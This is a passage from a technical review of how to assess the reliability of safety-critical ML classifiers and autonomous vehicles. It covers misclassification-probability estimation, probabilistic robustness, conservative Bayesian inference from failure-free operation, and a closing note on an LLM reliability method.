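Suppose 90% of images are clear, with an error rate of 0.01, and 10% are murky, with an error rate of 0.2. The true pmi is 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029. A sample of 100 images from the profile has about 90 clear and 10 murky images, and a plain average over them gives the right answer. Suppose instead that each image is weighted by its density and, for simplicity, that the two kinds take up equal room in the compressed space. The clear images then have a total weight of 90 × 0.9 = 81 and the murky ones 10 × 0.1 = 1. Murky images make up 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%, and the estimate falls to 0.0123, less than half the true value.

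The correct weight is the density of the operational profile divided by the density of the data that the regions came from. When the two densities are the same, every weight is 1. Dong and colleagues report the unweighted average, but treat it as the special case in which all inputs are equally likely. Under their own assumption about the data, the unweighted average is the better estimate of pmi. Weights are useful when the regions come from a balanced dataset, but then the assessor has to learn the profile from other data. The 2021 version for two dimensions avoids the problem because it counts every cell once.

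Double counting makes a classifier look better than it is whenever it does worse on rare inputs, and poor performance on rare inputs is the usual concern in safety work. Double counting may partly explain the low MNIST figure, since Dong and colleagues found that the weighted estimate for MNIST was far below the unweighted one.

Very uneven weights also make the confidence bound less reliable. If ten regions out of 1,000 carry 90% of the weight, the average is about as uncertain as one from 12 equally weighted regions. The published variance formula still divides by $k - 1$, as if all 1,000 regions counted equally. Dong and colleagues also assume that any error in the density and in the regions' error rates is negligible, so the formula omits it.

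### What happens inside a region

Both versions assume that inputs are spread uniformly within each small region. For CIFAR-10, the 2022 regions allow each pixel to change by up to 0.1, so a typical sample has random noise across the whole image, averaging 5% of the brightness range. Real variation in lighting or viewpoint looks quite different. The estimate therefore partly measures how accurately the network classifies noisy images, which may explain why it is so far above the test error.

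Researchers now study this local quantity as probabilistic robustness, the chance that a small random change leaves the classifier's answer intact. The definition still varies. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the answer after the change with the network's original answer, whether or not that was right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, compare it with the correct label, as astuteness does. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise counts a failure when any wrong class scores at least as high as the true one.

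Wang and colleagues also address the uniform assumption. They point out that an assessor rarely knows how disturbances are distributed, so they search a set of possible distributions for the one that gives the lowest robustness. In trials on three image datasets, this gave lower scores than the distributions researchers commonly assume. The assessor still has to justify the set. If it includes every possible distribution, the search finds the single worst change, which gives ordinary worst-case robustness.

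### The vehicle trials

Dong and colleagues applied the 2022 method to the simulated underwater vehicle from their hazard analysis. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. To estimate r, they removed images that showed more than one object, so the results don't cover such scenes.

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects, from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images. Most of the loss came from a few objects, especially the docking cage, whose score fell from 0.911 to 0.715.

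The second trial used a physical ground vehicle that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Average precision hardly changed for crossing signs but fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded from their pmi estimates that adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable if it improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy too much, an effect that an assessor who looked only at robustness would have missed.

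*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off on a larger scale, comparing 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Those methods kept more of that accuracy but gave less protection against deliberate attacks. Which is better for pmi depends on how often the system will receive disturbed images, which a benchmark cannot show.

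Dong and colleagues also applied their method to a medical model, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 simple random samples. This supports their way of finding rare errors, but it gives little evidence about whether the weights would match the patients a hospital will see.

### Testing where the system will be used

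An assessor who finds the error rate too high will want the developers to fix the errors that matter most. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed looking for operational adversarial examples, those relatively likely to occur in use. They cite an older study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal use to appear, so removing them would have done almost nothing for reliability.

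In the proposed plan, developers first learn the operational profile and build a dataset from it. They then pick starting images that are both common in use and likely to cause trouble, search near them for realistic failures, retrain the network on what they find, and estimate its reliability again. They repeat the steps after the first until the network meets its reliability target. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiments.

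The search for failures and the final estimate need separate data. The network will fail far more often on tests chosen to expose errors than on inputs in service, so its failure rate on those tests is not an estimate of pmi. After retraining, it may also do unusually well on the images that exposed its earlier mistakes. In his 2025 guide, Zhao lists the 2021 model as the work that explicitly ties probabilistic robustness to the operational profile, and says there is still no rigorous way to use such evidence to support claims about a whole system.

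## Updating the estimate with operating experience

Suppose robustness tests have given an assessor some confidence that a classifier's pfd is below a bound ε. The classifier then labels 1,000 images in trial service without a dangerous mistake. The assessor can use Bayes' theorem to update their confidence if they can state what they believed before the trial.

### Why a complete prior is hard to justify

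Ordinary Bayesian updating starts from a prior distribution, which spreads the assessor's belief over every possible value of the pfd. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues pointed out that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a distribution. They described the licensing of Sizewell B, where the main protection system's software was originally supposed to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. After a review of the whole plant's safety case, the regulators accepted 0.001 instead, and later statistical testing supported that figure.

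Assessors often avoid the difficulty by choosing a mathematically convenient curve. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give three curves from the same family, all with an average pfd of 0.0001. The first implies 60% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.0001, the second 63% and the third 83%. With enough failure data, these differences would eventually have little effect on the result. But a safety-critical system may have no failures at all, so the choice of curve can determine the result.

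### What the assessor puts in and gets out

With CBI, the assessor states only the features of the prior that they can defend, and gets the worst answer that any distribution with those features could give. Zhao and colleagues list four kinds of partial belief, which an assessor can use alone or together:

- the average pfd is no higher than some value;
- the pfd is at most ε, with confidence θ;
- the pfd is exactly zero, with some stated confidence;
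- the system will pass a given number of tests with at least some stated probability.

The result can be an expected pfd, the confidence that the pfd meets $p_{req}$, or the probability of handling a given number of future demands without failure. The 2011 paper dealt with the expected pfd, while Strigini and Povyakalo's 2013 model dealt with future demands. Some combinations of belief and result still had no theorem in 2020.

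The 2011 results show how much a little operating experience can help. An expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, but has seen no operation, can safely assume only that the next demand will fail with a probability of at most 0.0105. The bound is this high because, in the remaining 1% of cases, the system might always fail. After 50 failure-free demands the bound drops to 0.00057, since a very bad system would probably have failed by then.

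### The worst case, step by step

An assessor starts with confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, where ε is below $p_{req}$, and then sees $n$ demands without a failure. If the demands are independent, a system with pfd $x$ passes all of them with probability $(1-x)^n$.

The share θ of the assessor's belief has to lie between 0 and ε. The failure-free run supports the claim least if all of this share is at ε, since a better system would have been more likely to pass. The remaining $1-\theta$ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and $p_{req}$ would count in the claim's favour, so the worst prior puts it all just above $p_{req}$. A system there misses the requirement but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives

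$$\text{confidence in } p_{req} \;\geq\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_{req})^n}$$

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and $p_{req}$ = 0.001, the numerator after 1,000 demands is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814. The second term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, so confidence is at least 95.7%. After 5,000 demands, confidence is at least 99.9%.

After 1,000 demands, a uniform prior, which treats all values of the pfd as equally likely, gives only 63% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. It starts with 0.1% confidence in that bound, whereas the assessor above started with 90%. CBI uses conservative assumptions for everything the assessor has not specified, but it accepts the assessor's stated belief without testing it.

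The bound ε also has to be lower than the requirement $p_{req}$. If the two are equal, the formula gives a confidence of θ however many demands the system passes. If ε is higher, all the belief could lie between the two values, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

An assessor also cannot reuse the worst prior for one kind of result to calculate another. After 100 failure-free demands in this example, the prior above gives an expected pfd of 0.00018. The prior that is worst for the expected pfd gives 0.00049, nearly three times as much.

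### The road-testing studies

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues extended CBI to records that include failures. They asked how far self-driving cars must travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more fatal accidents than human drivers, whose rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used no prior belief and arrived at 275 million fatality-free miles. Zhao and colleagues set ε at one hundredth of the human rate.

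| Belief before testing | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers | Failure-free demands to show a pfd below 0.001, with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 830 |
| θ = 0.5 | 273 million | 3,270 |
| θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 5,710 |
| None (counting alone) | 275 million | 2,995 |

The studies give the mileages for 0.9, 0.1 and no prior belief; the other figures follow from the formulas. Prior belief reduces the testing needed only if it is fairly strong. In the last column, θ must be above roughly 0.56 for CBI to need fewer demands than counting.

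The saving also depends on where the belief comes from. Zhao and colleagues justify θ = 0.9 by assuming that the car has a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a neural network without such a backup, the belief would need another justification.

If the car in the first row had a fatal accident, the formula would require about 1.56 billion miles in total to restore the claim, more than 20 times the original distance. This figure also assumes that no car can have a fatality rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile. Without a lower limit of this kind, the worst prior could place the favourable belief on a fatality rate of zero. One accident would rule out that rate, and no later mileage could restore confidence.

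Classifiers that can fail in two ways have a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Suppose the assessor sets a floor only for the total failure rate, and the log records one missed danger. The floor leaves open the possibility that a good monitor might only raise false alarms, so the missed danger permanently reduces guaranteed confidence to zero. If the log records only that a failure occurred, confidence can recover, so the less detailed log supports a stronger claim. An assessor can avoid the permanent zero by justifying a separate floor for each kind of failure.

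### Where θ could come from

The 2020 framework does not set a value for θ. Zhao and colleagues mention expert judgement, records of verification tools' reliability, and a possible repository of networks developed in similar ways. They also argue, reasonably, that everyone who relies on a safety case has to judge confidence somehow.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the fraction of earlier systems that passed similar verification and turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. The assessor would reduce this figure to allow for weak records, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation.

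Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for drawing out expert judgement. Interviewers might describe several possible records of success and failure and ask experts how surprised they would be by each. This makes the judgement easier to audit, but it doesn't identify a single correct θ. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each.

For a neural network, θ must reflect doubt about the method of estimating the pmi as well as sampling error, because the estimate for the MNIST digits fell by a factor of 77 between two versions of the method. A 97.5% confidence bound on the estimated pmi doesn't justify setting θ = 0.975, since the bound covers only sampling error. Any operating data that went into the prior can't be counted again among the $n$ demands.

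A small doubt about a reliability claim can account for most of the estimated probability of failure. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system that has a 90% chance of meeting a target of $10^{-7}$ and a 10% chance of being as bad as $10^{-2}$. Its overall probability of failure is about $10^{-3}$, nearly all of it from the second case. He suggests adding "backup claims" about how bad the system could be if the main argument is wrong. If the assessor could show that the probability of failure would then be no worse than $10^{-4}$, the overall figure would fall to about $10^{-5}$. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

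### Demands that resemble each other

The derivation treats each demand as an independent test. The 2020 paper acknowledged doubts about this assumption and called for further study, but said the effect of dependence between demands should be negligible when failures are rare or absent. Salako and Zhao found that the effect can be large.

Salako and Zhao used a model in which the probability of a failure straight after another failure can differ from the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If it is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case, a system that passes the first demand passes all the others too, so 1,000 successes are no more informative than one. Salako and Zhao gave this kind of clustering a prior probability of only 5%, yet as failure-free tests accumulated, guaranteed confidence rose, reached a peak and then fell towards zero.

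The formula above can show why. In this example, θ is still 0.9 at ε = 0.0001, but one percentage point of the remaining belief goes to a system that misses the requirement and has perfectly clustered outcomes. Confidence reaches about 98% after 4,000 to 5,000 failure-free demands, then drops to 38% after 50,000. By then, a system with a pfd of 0.0001 should have failed about five times, while the clustered system would almost certainly have had no failures. In practice, a record with no failures may mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking software missed the failures.

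Evidence against clustering helps the assessor most, because in Salako and Zhao's model confidence keeps growing if the assessor can rule clustering out. They also report preliminary results in which some prior belief in a pfd of exactly zero greatly reduces the problem. Their theorem still requires a complete prior for the pfd, but only partial beliefs about dependence.

For a camera, the simplest remedy is to count each encounter with a sign as one demand. If 1,000 frames come from 20 encounters, and the same ε and $p_{req}$ apply to encounters, this lowers the guaranteed confidence from 95.7% to 90.2%.

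### A different operational profile

A system's failure-free operation in summer may be only weak evidence that it will be reliable in winter. Bishop and Povyakalo published a conservative bound in 2017 for systems whose test profile differs from their operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues proposed adapting it for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

The assessor can calculate a simple bound if they know how much the profile can change. If no kind of input becomes more than 20 times as common, and the error rate for each kind stays the same, the pfd can rise by at most a factor of 20. To guarantee a pfd of at most 0.001 on the new route, the assessor would have to show a pfd of at most 0.00005 on the old one. That is below the ε of 0.0001 used above, so no amount of experience on the old route would be enough. If the new route has inputs that never occurred on the old one, there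 is no bound.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely in winter and must now operate in summer. To support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, they use the share of difficult scenarios, which is 14% in winter driving and 9% in summer driving. With θ = 0.8 for each season, ε = 0.0001 and a target of 0.001, they report 84.4% confidence that the car meets the target in summer after 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%.

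These figures appear too high to be guaranteed minimums. For the summer scenarios alone, the formula for one system gives 82.7%. With the winter scenarios added, the following prior meets all the stated conditions and gives only 84.7%:

| Share of belief | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 |
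| 10% | 0 | Just above 0.001 |

The approach may still be useful, but on these conditions winter driving contributes less than the paper reports.

### A retrained network

Retraining can change a network's answer to any input, so the old version's operating record doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao addressed this problem in 2020 for software that engineers replace with a version they believe to be better. The assessor states a confidence, φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) considers the two failure rates together.

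Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to match human drivers in the first row of the table. If φ is 1, the new version needs no further testing. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

This apparent paradox arises because the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than a human driver, but believes only that the new version is no worse than the old. More driving by the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one, because it becomes more likely that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not. If developers repeat the verification after retraining, the assessor may be able to justify a θ for the new version directly.

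Zhao and colleagues tried extrapolating from a history of steady improvement, using 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, but they could not support a safety claim about the latest version, because an update that made the car worse would not show up until the next failure.

### Operating before confidence is high

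Most of these calculations require experience that a new system doesn't have. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose starting with a few vehicles and letting the fleet grow only as fast as the evidence allows. They estimate a confidence horizon instead of the pfd. This is how much longer the fleet can operate before the risk of any accident exceeds an agreed limit.

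If an assessor has 90% confidence that the pfd is exactly zero and wants a 95% chance of no accident, the fleet can do about three times as much driving as it has already done safely. After one safe year, a fleet of constant size could run for three more. If vehicles have been joining at a steady rate since the start, the same amount of driving will take only one more year.

A sudden expansion of the fleet shortens the horizon. In one example, five vehicles operate for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon falls to ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

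A neural classifier is unlikely to have a pfd of exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues allow an approximation when the pfd has a small upper bound ε, provided that ε multiplied by the amount of operation stays far below the acceptable risk. If ε is one accident per 100 million kilometres, this product reaches 1% after a million kilometres, but if ε is 0.0001 per image, it reaches 1% after 100 images. The method therefore suits a whole vehicle with effective backups much better than a camera's classifier on its own.

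### Language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* introduces a related method called HIP-LLM. Because a language model performs many tasks, the method arranges them in a hierarchy of domains and subdomains. Operational profiles at several levels describe how people use the model. Results from each subdomain also contribute to the reliability estimates for related ones, which helps when a subdomain has little test data.

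Like CBI, HIP-LLM starts from a set of priors, but it reports the whole range of results they produce. Someone still has to estimate how often each kind of request will occur and decide what counts as a failure, which is harder for an open-ended answer than for an image label. The paper warns against applying its results to long conversations or to models that work as agents, where one step affects the next. Those uses would need a model of this dependence, which the paper leaves to future work.
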